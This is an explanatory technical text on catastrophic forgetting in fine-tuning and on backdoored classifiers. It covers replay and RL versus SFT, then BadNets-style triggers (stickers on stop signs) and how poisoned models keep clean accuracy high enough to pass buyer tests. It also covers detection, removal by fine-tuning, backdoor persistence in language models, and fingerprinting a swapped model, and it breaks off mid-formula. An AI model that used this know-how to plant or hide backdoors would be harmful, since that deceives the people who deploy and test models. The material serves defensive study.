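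In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) taught the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and tested it on nine groups of older abilities. A lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 points but prevented a loss of 9.27 points on the old ones. On a chemistry task, choosing settings by the new score alone gained 2.2 points and lost 7.1 elsewhere. However, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that small learning rates require many more training steps.

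Joshi and colleagues found that most of the lost accuracy was on tests where the model had to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution. Multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable, so a check made up of multiple-choice questions could miss much of the damage. They also tracked how far the weights moved, by several measures, and found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not, so someone comparing two weight files can't judge the harm from how much the weights changed.

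### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

All the language-model fine-tuning described so far is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce answers from a dataset. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Two groups reported in 2025 that RL causes much less forgetting than SFT.

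In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task at a time and measured the average loss in performance on other tasks. The answers used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came from a larger model. The reinforcement learning (RL) method was GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

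| New task | Model | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Following instructions | Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| General knowledge | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| General knowledge | Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
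| Arithmetic puzzles | Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern in a 3-billion-parameter language model and a robot-control model, after trying dozens of settings for each method. They explain it by how close the model's outputs stay to the original's. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ*y* *p*old(*y*) × log(*p*old(*y*) / *p*new(*y*))

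If a classifier's probabilities for cat, chicken and dog change from 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10 to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, the KL divergence is 0.12.

RL keeps this number low because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 50% of the time, correctly in one wording 40% of the time, and correctly in another wording 10% of the time. Rewarding correct answers moves it towards an 80–20 split between the two wordings. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions with only correct answers, this one is closest to the original when KL is measured in the opposite direction. Its divergence is 0.69, while an SFT dataset that always used the rarer wording would push the model to 2.30, even though every label is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simple classifier, in which fitting the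 style of correct answers can disturb earlier predictions.

To test the explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on clothing photos and digits, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the change in the weights, scaled by Fisher information as in EWC, explained 58%. When the researchers chose SFT labels that were all correct and as close as possible to the network's existing answers, the network forgot even less after SFT than after RL. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

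Chen and colleagues agree that the protection against forgetting comes from training on the model's own current answers. Removing the explicit KL divergence penalty that RL usually includes made little difference in most of their tests. SFT on correct answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but most of it disappeared when they collected fresh answers at the start of each pass.

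However, they found a weaker link with KL divergence (a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks). In one small Llama model trained on general knowledge, SFT on another model's answers produced a larger divergence than SFT on its own answers (48.4 against 39.3), but the model lost fewer points (28.9 against 34.6).

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a sharper exception in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions with SFT, then continued with RL. The RL model kept more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's. They suggest that internal structure matters more than output drift. The RL model still used about 68% of the attention heads that the original model relied on, while the SFT model used about 52%.

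This weakens the KL explanation without refuting it. Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task, but Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old ones. The result comes from a single model, and the heads were those it used for chemistry questions, which belong to the new task. The RL run started from the SFT model, so the comparison shows what RL does after SFT, which may differ from what RL does when it replaces SFT.

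Joshi and colleagues question how large RL's advantage is. They repeated the worst case in Chen and colleagues' table, Llama trained on general knowledge, and reproduced the severe forgetting with a high learning rate and large batches. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched RL on the new task and lost almost nothing elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, in SFT on a model's own answers, but found that the model learned too little. The smaller batches may explain why the results differ, because they give the model more updates in the same number of passes over the data.

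Training on the model's own answers still helped in some cases. On US bar exam questions, Joshi and colleagues' best SFT run gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere. A method that trains on the model's own answers, with the dataset's answers as a guide, gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. It also worked across a wider range of learning rates. With SFT, the same data can leave a model's old abilities intact or ruin them depending on two settings, so a tester can't infer from a large drop what the model was trained on.

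## Replay of earlier training data

Replay, also called rehearsal, keeps some old examples in the training data, so the loss rises when the network starts to get them wrong. Unlike regularisation, it does not limit how far the network can move from its old weights or outputs. Replaying retained images protected the network in AMUN's comparison of unlearning methods.

If a share *r* of the training examples is old, the network minimises

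mixed loss = (1 − *r*) × loss on new data + *r* × loss on old data

When *r* = 0, this is ordinary fine-tuning. *Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay* (2023) describes a common version that adds the two losses, which is the same as setting *r* = 0.5 and doubling the learning rate.

### Why a small share can be enough

A step on the mixed loss changes the old loss by approximately

−η × [(1 − *r*) × (*g*new · *g*old) + *r* × (*g*old · *g*old)]

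The first dot product measures interference from the new data. When it is negative, training on the new data raises the old loss. The second is the old gradient multiplied by itself, so it is never negative and can only lower the old loss. While the network still classifies the old examples confidently, their residuals are close to zero and replay barely changes the weights. As the network forgets them, the residuals grow and replay changes the weights more.

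Suppose a tenth of the data is old, and an old example overlaps half as strongly with the new examples as with itself. At the start, the residual is 0.9 on the new examples and 0.02 on the old one. Each step pushes the old example's score down by 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405 units, while replay pushes it up by only 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. But the new residual shrinks as the network learns. When it reaches 0.05, the downward push is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0225, and an old residual of 0.225 is enough to cancel it, which means the network still gives the old label a probability of 0.775.

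The network may temporarily get the old example wrong, because replay's upward push is at most 0.1. With 1% replay the limit is 0.01, so the network keeps getting worse on the old example until the residual on the new data falls to about 0.02.

*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method based on this pattern. The method scores each old text by how much the model's loss on it has risen since training began. It scores each new text by how much worse the model does on it than a second model that has already learned the new material. The highest-scoring texts of either kind go into the next batch. Old texts all start with a score of zero, so training begins almost entirely on new text. As the model started to forget, the share of old text rose to between 19% and 32% near the end of training.

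Ordinary examples protect clean accuracy in the same way when an attacker adds a backdoor to a finished model.

### A memory of 85 images

Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, tested how little old data an image classifier needs. They randomly divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into groups of five. They used three groups to choose the training settings, then trained a small ResNet on the other 17 in turn, showing it each new image once. During testing, they gave the network each image's group, so it chose among only five classes.

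The memory kept one image per class, reaching 85 by the end, or about 0.2% of the training images. Each step combined ten new images with ten from the memory, so the replay share *r* was a half even though the memory was small.

Without replay, average accuracy over the 17 groups was 40.6% at the end of training. With one stored image per class, it was 56.2%, and average forgetting fell from 27 points to 13. With 13 images per class, accuracy reached 68.5%, about the same as a network trained on all the groups together (68.3%).

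The best way to fill the memory depended on its size. Reservoir sampling, which gives every past image the same chance of being in the memory, produced the 68.5% result, compared with 64.3% for a method that reserves an equal number of places for each class. But when the memory had room for only one image per class, reservoir sampling sometimes dropped whole classes by chance, and its accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 56.2% for the other method.

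A small memory also means that the same examples are replayed many times. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) calculates that an image stored early in a 500-image memory can be replayed about 5,000 times. A network could memorise such images without remembering anything else about their classes.

Chaudhry and colleagues used rotated digits to test whether a network memorises a small set of stored examples, keeping one image of each digit from the first task. The network memorised the ten images. When it trained on them alone, its accuracy on the first task fell from 85% to 40%. When it trained on them together with a second task, it did better on the first task than a network trained on the second task alone. The new images apparently kept the network from fitting the ten old ones too closely. This protection depends on the tasks being compatible. When the rotation made some digits look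 like others, such as an upside-down 2 that resembles a 5, accuracy on the first task was 30%, lower than after training on the ten images alone.

*Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) found a milder effect in reinforcement learning. A memory that held one in 200 past experiences led to slightly more forgetting than larger memories, possibly because of overfitting.

### Old text in language-model training

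A much smaller share of replayed text can reduce forgetting in a language model. When Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean at a moderate learning rate, its average loss on old kinds of text rose by 0.137. When those old kinds made up 1% of the training text, the loss rose by 0.099, or 27.7% less. In OLMo 2 1B, the same share prevented 38.4% of the forgetting.

Thede and colleagues tested larger shares of replayed data. They trained Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, on about 12.4 billion tokens, a mix of legal text and text from the model's original training data. The total was fixed, so adding original data reduced the amount of legal text.

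| Share of old text | Loss on legal text | Rise in loss on general text | Accuracy lost on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 points |
| 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 points |
| 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 points |
| 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 points |

The model's loss on legal text was 1.492 before this training. Raising replay from 0% to 10% prevented 77% of the rise in general loss, and the model learned the legal text just as well. Raising it from 20% to 50% helped much less and made the model slightly worse at legal text. Each row comes from a single run, so differences of a few thousandths in legal loss are not meaningful.

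Replay was less effective at preventing drops in accuracy than increases in loss. With 10% old text, the model's scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and languages still fell by more than half as much as they did without replay. A developer who tracked only the loss would overestimate how much replay had helped.

Heavy replay slowed learning more clearly when the new material was German. With 65% old text, the model's loss on German improved by about 12% less than without replay. Roughly doubling the training closed most of the gap, so a developer using heavy replay can either accept less new learning or use more computing time.

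How much a model forgets also depends on which old text is replayed. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of choosing the same amount of replay data, and the model forgot noticeably less when the data covered a wider range of facts. According to *When to Review* (2026), random replay can also repeat examples the model still remembers and miss those it could easily forget.

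Replay on Demand avoids some of this waste. On German, it chose the most easily forgotten kinds of text up to 2.1 times as often as random selection would have. On legal text, its replay share averaged 21% and general loss rose by 0.071, compared with 0.082 for a fixed share of 20%. It takes more compute because the model has to score twice as many texts as it trains on, and the second model has to be trained first.

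Replay also can't prevent forgetting in a network that has no spare capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* fine-tuned two small models on Spanish while penalising changes in their predictions on old text. The model previously trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the one trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter lost some English with every gain in Spanish.

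### Substitutes for the original data

A trainer may not have the old examples. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data, and a hospital may not be allowed to keep patients' X-rays for replay. Even a small set of stored examples contains real people's data, and those people may later ask the owner to delete it.

In 1995 the psychologist Anthony Robins proposed pseudo-rehearsal, which needs no stored examples. The trainer feeds random inputs to the old network, records its outputs, and uses the input-output pairs as replay data. This preserves the network's behaviour on random inputs but may do little to preserve it on photos, which look nothing like random pixels. Generative replay uses a second network to produce realistic imitations of the old examples. The imitations can omit rare cases, and the classifier also learns the generator's mistakes.

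A language model can generate its own replay text. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes a tiny model that learned addition, then reversing digits, then sorting digits, then another kind of addition. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. It forgot nothing when training included replay examples generated by a copy of the model saved before each new task.

The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model produced text resembling its original training data, such as articles, stories and code. The researchers then taught it Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and penalised any change in its predictions on the generated text. This almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

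Text from another model's training data worked equally well with this penalty. But when Llama trained on that text in the ordinary way, by learning to predict each next token, it forgot more than it did with no replay, probably because the text was new to it. The penalty only trains the model to keep its old predictions, so unfamiliar text does less harm.

Borrowed text isn't always harmful under ordinary training. Thede and colleagues used Nemotron's data as a substitute for the unpublished data of Qwen3.5-9B. With a 10% share of this data, accuracy fell by 7.0 points after legal training instead of 14.7, and general loss rose by 0.075 instead of 0.571. The loss figure probably overstates the benefit, because they measured it on the same kind of borrowed text and the model could improve by learning that text.

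An attacker doesn't need the original data to keep a modified model's scores high. But replay protects only what the replayed examples cover, so a tester is more likely to find damage with unusual questions than with a well-known benchmark.

The old model's outputs on new examples can also substitute for earlier training data, as in Learning without Forgetting. In *iCaRL*, Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) compared these outputs with stored images. A network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in random order, a few at a time, and had to choose among all the classes it had seen so far. Its memory held 2,000 images, shared equally among those classes, so by the end each class had 20. The table gives the average accuracy after each batch of classes.

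| Classes per batch | Stored images only | Old outputs only | Both | Full iCaRL method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0% | 11.7% | 36.6% | 57.0% |
| 10 | 58.1% | 44.4% | 59.3% | 64.1% |
| 50 | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.2% | 68.6% |

The full method uses both stored images and old outputs, but it assigns a new photo to the class whose stored images have the most similar average features. Without stored images or old outputs, the network eventually predicted only classes from the latest batch, so with ten classes per batch it could get at most 10% of the final test right.

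Training the network to copy its old outputs worked best when there was only one update. With two classes per batch there were 49 updates, and each copied the outputs of a network that had already forgotten something. In that case, adding old outputs to the stored images made accuracy much worse than using the images alone, probably because errors built up with each update.

Han and colleagues trained the language model Qwen on new Korean text and penalised it for departing from its old predictions on that text. The penalty prevented 96% of the forgetting but also at least 95% of the learning, because the training was supposed to change those predictions. The penalty in *Forgetting in Language Models* worked because it applied to text resembling the old data.

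### Replay compared with regularisation

Chaudhry and colleagues also tested EWC, using the same networks and the same new images as for replay.

| Images | No protection | EWC | Replay, one image per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits | 53.5% | 63.1% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.6% | 41.2% | 56.2% |
| miniImagenet | 34.7% | 37.7% | 49.0% |
| Birds | 55.7% | 55.0% | 65.0% |

Replay performed best on all four tasks. EWC came closest to matching it on shuffled digits, the kind of task its inventors first used to demonstrate it. The setup may have put EWC at a disadvantage, because its penalty is based on the assumption that training on the old task has reached a minimum of the loss, and one pass through the images may not be enough to reach one.

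Replay was not much slower either. On CIFAR-100, training took 87 seconds without protection against forgetting, 116 with replay and 159 with EWC. On the bird dataset, replay took slightly longer than EWC.

A third method, A-GEM, uses the stored images only to check each update. If the dot product of the new gradient and the gradient on the stored images is negative, it removes the part of the update that would raise the loss on those images. With one image per class, A-GEM reached 54.9% on CIFAR-100, close to replay's 56.2%, but it took 230 seconds. With 13 images per class, it scored more than five points below the best replay method. Training on the old images is more effective than only preventing harm at each step, since it can also repair damage.

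Replay has a similar advantage in language models. In Han and colleagues' Qwen experiment, replay with 1% old text prevented 27.7% of the forgetting, and Korean learning stayed within the normal variation between runs. An equal penalty on every weight reduced that learning by 4.4% when it was strong enough to prevent 29.3% of the forgetting. A stronger penalty prevented 64.3% of the forgetting but reduced the learning by 15.4%.

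In *Forgetting in Language Models*, a 205-million-parameter model trained on mathematics learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning. Replay prevented most of the forgetting. In a separate test on Spanish, replay also allowed a high learning rate without the forgetting it usually causes, so the model reached the target sooner.

Trainers can combine replay with other protections. In October 2026, Han and colleagues reported that 1% replay and their change to the optimiser together prevented 79.8% of the forgetting in the Qwen experiment, while the optimiser change alone prevented 69.5%. If the two methods worked independently, replay would remove 27.7% of the forgetting that the optimiser change left behind, for a total of 78.0%, so their effects barely overlapped. In OLMo 2 1B, the combination prevented 74.4% of the forgetting, compared with the 64.8% predicted by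 the same calculation.

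## Checking the accuracy of a backdoored image classifier

Someone who downloads an image classifier, or pays a company to train one, can test it on photos that the trainer never saw. In *BadNets*, one of the first papers on backdoors, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) asked whether this test would expose a hidden trigger. They imagined a buyer who rejects any model below a chosen accuracy. Most of the backdoored models scored within a percentage point of an honestly trained one, but two traffic-sign models fell further behind.

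### Digits and traffic signs

Gu and colleagues trained a digit classifier with no backdoor, which misread 0.50% of ordinary test images. They trained a backdoored version to read each digit as the next one up whenever a small bright mark appeared in the corner, so a marked 3 was read as a 4. This version misread 0.48% of ordinary images and gave the attacker's intended answer on more than 99% of marked ones. They also trained 90 networks that each misread one particular digit as another when the mark appeared. These networks' error rates on ordinary images were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the classifier with no backdoor.

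The traffic-sign models sorted US road signs into three classes. The attacker's trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, meant to make a backdoored model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

| Model | Stop signs | Speed limits | Warning signs | Average | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 89.7% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 87.8% | 82.9% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
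| Picture of a bomb | 88.4% | 76.3% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 89.9% | 84.7% | 93.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The backdoor also worked on a real stop sign. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

Another model gave a random wrong answer whenever a sign had the yellow square on it. It classified 86.4% of clean signs correctly, but only 1.3% of signs with the square. The square alone did little harm, since the model without a backdoor still classified 82.0% of those signs correctly.

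Gu and colleagues describe this model's clean accuracy as only marginally lower than the honest model's, and the bomb model's as comparable to the honest model's. But a buyer who required 88% clean accuracy would have rejected these two models and accepted the yellow-square and flower models. Modifications trained alongside ordinary data often leave clean accuracy almost unchanged.

### Accuracy by class

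A test of clean accuracy is best at detecting crude edits, such as training on wrong labels, which destroyed one network's accuracy in four updates. It also works well against an attacker who has neither the original data nor a good substitute to replay.

The test can also expose damage concentrated in one class. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier attack on a classifier that many users train together. The attacker corrupted 10% of the training data, which made the network misclassify one class 99% of the time. They note that a validation set would probably have revealed the misclassification.

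Average accuracy becomes less sensitive to damage in a single class as the number of classes grows. If a network has 94% accuracy on every class, all classes are equally common, and it loses one class completely, that class's accuracy falls by 94 points, but the average falls by only 9.4 points with ten classes, 0.94 with a hundred and 0.09 with a thousand.

In the bomb model, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, while average accuracy fell by 2.9. Judging by the averages in the table, speed-limit signs made up about 23% of the test signs, so the 12-point fall lowered the average by about 2.7 points. The yellow-square model lost 5.4 points on speed-limit signs but gained 2.3 on warning signs, which were about twice as common, so its average fell by 0.7.

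All three models in the table lost accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class. The poisoned images may have taught the networks to treat a sticker as part of the evidence for a speed limit, which would lower their confidence on speed-limit signs without one.

A confusion matrix gives more detail than an accuracy score because it counts how often the network gives each answer for each true class. Suppose a ten-class network used to get 900 of 1,000 cat photos right and now gets 840. If the 60 new errors are spread across the nine wrong classes, about seven each, the network has become generally worse at recognising cats. If all 60 photos are now labelled "dog", the boundary between cats and dogs has moved. Training on one repeated label instead makes the network give that label more often to photos of every class.

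None of these tables can reveal a backdoor directly. The flower model was slightly more accurate than the clean model on ordinary stop signs, but it misclassified 93.7% of stop signs with a flower sticker. To detect a change like this, a tester needs images with the trigger, or test inputs chosen so that small changes in the weights alter the model's output.

### How large a fall has to be

Part of any difference in accuracy comes from chance in the choice of test images. For a network with accuracy *p* on *n* independent images, the typical size of this error is

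standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a classifier's true accuracy is 94%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 0.24 percentage points with 10,000 images and 1.06 points with 500. About 95% of results lie within two standard errors of the true value, so a measured accuracy of 92% with 500 images would be unremarkable.

The same problem affects accuracy by class. With 1,000 images per class, the standard error for each class is 0.75 points. Someone who checks ten classes and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the risk to 0.5% per class brings the overall risk back to about 5%.

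A paired comparison is much more sensitive. It runs the original model and the suspect model on the same images and counts only those where one is right and the other wrong. Suppose that, out of 10,000 images, 80 turn from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 50 images, or 0.5 points. If neither model were really better, each of the 110 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The difference between the two counts would then typically be about √110, or 10.5, so

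*z* = 50/√110 = 4.8

A result this far from zero would occur by chance only about twice in a million comparisons. If the tester had only the two accuracy figures and treated them as coming from separate sets of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be 0.34 points, and the same drop in accuracy would give a *z* of about 1.5, which is weak evidence.

This calculation tests only whether accuracy fell, since equal numbers of newly correct and newly wrong answers would give a *z* of zero. An unmodified copy of the same file should give the same answers, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

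An honestly retrained model can differ from the original in both its accuracy and its individual predictions. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Two such networks also disagree on roughly as many test images as each gets wrong, about 560 of the 10,000.

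The difference between two of these runs has a standard deviation of about 0.21 points. A fall of 0.5 points would therefore be about 2.4 standard deviations, which is unusual but much less striking than the paired result suggests. Most of this variation comes from luck on particular test images. When Jordan split the test set in half, the top quarter of networks on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

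### Real falls with other causes

After ruling out chance, a tester still has to explain the fall in accuracy. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks in pairs, using the same settings and random seed within each pair. One network in each pair had a BadNets backdoor, and the other had at most ten poisoned training images, too few to create the backdoor. Over eleven pairs, the backdoored networks were on average 2.06 percentage points less accurate. This gap is larger than in most of the original BadNets models, perhaps because images with the trigger replaced a tenth of the ordinary training images instead of being added to them.

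Changing the learning-rate schedule made a larger difference. Networks without a backdoor reached 93.71% accuracy when the learning rate fell gradually during training, but only 91.09% when it stayed constant. A buyer who found a model two points below the expected accuracy could not tell from accuracy alone whether it had a backdoor or a badly chosen learning-rate schedule.

Attempts to remove a backdoor can also lower accuracy, even when there is none to remove. When Xu and colleagues applied eight defences to their networks without a working backdoor, seven lowered accuracy by between 0.13 points (fine-tuning) and 5.70 points, and the eighth lowered it by 33 points. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by about two points on networks trained with a constant learning rate for another attack, because it completed training that had stopped too early.

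*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduces a defence called Activation Clustering. The defence takes all the training images that share a label, records the activity each one produces in the network's last hidden layer, and uses that activity to sort them into two groups. Any images with an added trigger should form a small group of their own, because the network recognises them by different features. The defender can then remove that group and retrain. Chen and colleagues say the method maintains accuracy on ordinary inputs.

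*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) applied a defense that sorts training images into two groups and discards those it judges to be backdoored. On a CIFAR-100 network with a BadNets backdoor, clean accuracy fell from 67.2% to 58.2%, and the backdoor survived. Accuracy probably fell because the sorting always produces two groups, even when no image carries a trigger, so a wrong decision discards clean images. This matters because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that the score for how cleanly the groups separate was sometimes higher for entirely clean sets than for sets with backdoor images.

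This nine-point drop in accuracy came from an attempt to repair a model, and it was about three times as large as the bomb model's. The size of a drop is therefore not a reliable sign of whether an attacker caused it.

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most did not discuss what the defence does to a clean model. In their tests on CIFAR-100 networks without a backdoor, average accuracy ranged from 3.6% to 82.4% depending on which of 13 defences they applied. They used each defence's default settings, so better tuning would probably have avoided some of the damage. A fairer test for tampering would give a trusted network the same official training and defences as the suspect one, then compare the two.

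### Fine-tuning as a defence

A backdoor is learned, so fine-tuning on clean images can make the network forget it. But Zhu and colleagues point out that a well-trained network already has a small loss on clean images, so further training on them barely changes its weights.

The learning rate used in fine-tuning strongly affects whether a backdoor survives. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor from the Blended attack, which overlays a faint pattern on the whole image. After 100 passes at the ordinary learning rate, the attack still succeeded 97.8% of the time. When they instead repeatedly raised the rate to a high value and lowered it again, attack success fell from 99.8% to 8.1% and clean accuracy stayed high. The high rates disrupt the backdoor, and the low rates then repair the damage to the main task.

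Removing the backdoor by fine-tuning required plenty of clean data. With only a tenth of the fine-tuning set, the Blended attack still succeeded 95.4% of the time. Tripling the highest learning rate removed the backdoor in almost all cases, but lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 91.9% to 88.1%.

Ordinary fine-tuning worked better against backdoors when the user was adapting the model to a new task. When Sha and colleagues retrained the whole of a backdoored image encoder on a new dataset, the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 12.7% in one pass.

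In Sha and colleagues' experiments, 10% of the training images carried the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* that plain fine-tuning removes backdoors at this poisoning rate but generally fails at 5% or less. When 1% of the images carried a BadNets trigger, fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy from 94.52% to 92.12% and left attack success at 99.83%. The network's owner would see a clear drop in accuracy even though the backdoor still worked.

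Min and colleagues explain the failure by looking at the features that feed the last layer. When many training images are poisoned, images carrying the trigger form a separate cluster, and retraining the last layer is enough to stop the model from classifying them as the target class. When few are poisoned, images carrying the trigger mix with ordinary images of that class, so the last layer cannot easily separate the two.

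To test this, Min and colleagues replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it, and retrained the layers before it. Across four attacks with little poisoned data, attack success averaged 15%, compared with 74% after plain fine-tuning, and clean accuracy was 0.8 points lower. Their final method retrains all layers and adds a penalty that pushes the last layer away from its old weights, the opposite of what EWC does. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists other defences that add constraints to fine-tuning, including one that uses Fisher information to weaken the backdoor.

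Results also vary between setups for the same attack. Xu and colleagues counted a backdoor as removed if its success rate fell to 5% or less. Fine-tuning removed BadNets in all eleven runs of one setup but in only one of eight runs of another. The setups differed in network design and the share of poisoned images, among other things, so the cause of the difference is unclear. BadNets may also be unusually easy to remove. Against four other attacks, fine-tuning and two related methods removed the backdoor in only one of 69 runs.

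A network may remain vulnerable even after its backdoor is successfully removed. After Sha and colleagues removed a BadNets backdoor, an attacker could restore it with two passes through poisoned data, while a clean network needed seven passes to learn the backdoor.

Evidence from language models is mixed as well. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoors often persist through later fine-tuning, but *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training a model to ignore one known trigger also weakened its response to other triggers. The second paper suggests that a defender could plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, which might also remove an attacker's backdoor.

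### Backdoors in regularly updated models

Many owners retrain their models for reasons unrelated to backdoors, and whether a backdoor survives depends partly on which layers they change. Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored US sign model to Swedish signs by retraining only its last layers. The adapted model was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for one adapted from a clean model. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean one. The retraining had not changed the earlier layers, which still responded to the trigger. Gu and colleagues also made stronger versions of the backdoor. One cut accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1%, but its accuracy on ordinary signs was only 68.3%, so a buyer would have had a better chance of noticing it.

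*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) studied networks whose owners regularly fine-tune all the layers to keep up with changing data. The researchers simulated the changes by rotating handwritten digits four degrees further at each update, or by gradually shifting the colours of CIFAR-10 photos. An attacker poisoned the data once, and all later updates used clean images. Li and colleagues measured a backdoor's survivability as the number of later updates during which it still worked more than half the time.

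The backdoors faded over successive updates, while accuracy on clean images stayed about the same. The backdoors disappeared faster when the data changed more between updates, and they usually lasted longer when the attacker planted them during the original training rather than in a later update.

Li and colleagues also analysed a simplified case in which the loss has a single, bowl-shaped minimum. If a share α of the training data carries the trigger, the poisoned weights differ from the clean ones by at most

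α*G* / [α*c*trigger + (1 − α)*c*clean]

Here *G* is the size of the gradient of the loss on images with the trigger, measured at the clean weights, and the two *c* values are lower bounds on the curvature of the losses on triggered and clean images. If both *c* values are 1, the limit is α*G*, so doubling the share of poisoned data doubles the limit. The effect of more poisoned data should therefore take longer to undo.

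In the experiments, adding poisoned data made the backdoor last longer only up to a certain share of the data. Beyond that, adding more made it fade sooner. A deep network's loss doesn't have a single bowl-shaped minimum, and Li and colleagues don't explain the reversal.

Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 removed the backdoors at the first update, but after 15 updates it had also cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 60%. Raising the rate to 0.5 and then lowering it to zero within each update removed most of the backdoors just as quickly and kept clean accuracy at 91%. These results depend on the attacker poisoning the data only once, since backdoors lasted longer when poisoned images kept arriving.

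A fading backdoor can also be harder to detect. Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, searches for a small change to the image that makes the network assign almost every input to one class. To find a backdoor that works only half the time, Li and colleagues had to relax this requirement. Clean networks then scored 2.27 on average, above the threshold of 2 at which the detector reports a backdoor.

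## Test inputs built to reveal a changed model

A company that pays a cloud provider to run its classifier has to rely on black-box tests, because a dishonest provider could report the hash of the original model file while running a different model. Ordinary accuracy tests may miss a backdoor or a compressed version of the model that the provider runs to save money.

*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) proposes checking such a model with a few "sensitive samples", images whose labels are likely to change if the weights do. The company builds them from its own copy of the model, records that copy's labels, and later sends the images to the provider like any others. If a label differs, the provider is running a changed model.

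### Finding a sensitive image

Suppose someone changes the weights by an unknown amount Δ*W*. If the change is small, each output *i* on an image *x* moves by approximately

change in output *i* ≈ *g*i(*x*) · Δ*W*

where *g*i(*x*) is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. The company can't calculate this without knowing Δ*W*. But if every direction of change is equally likely, the average of the squared dot product is

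|*g*i(*x*)|² × |Δ*W*|² / number of weights

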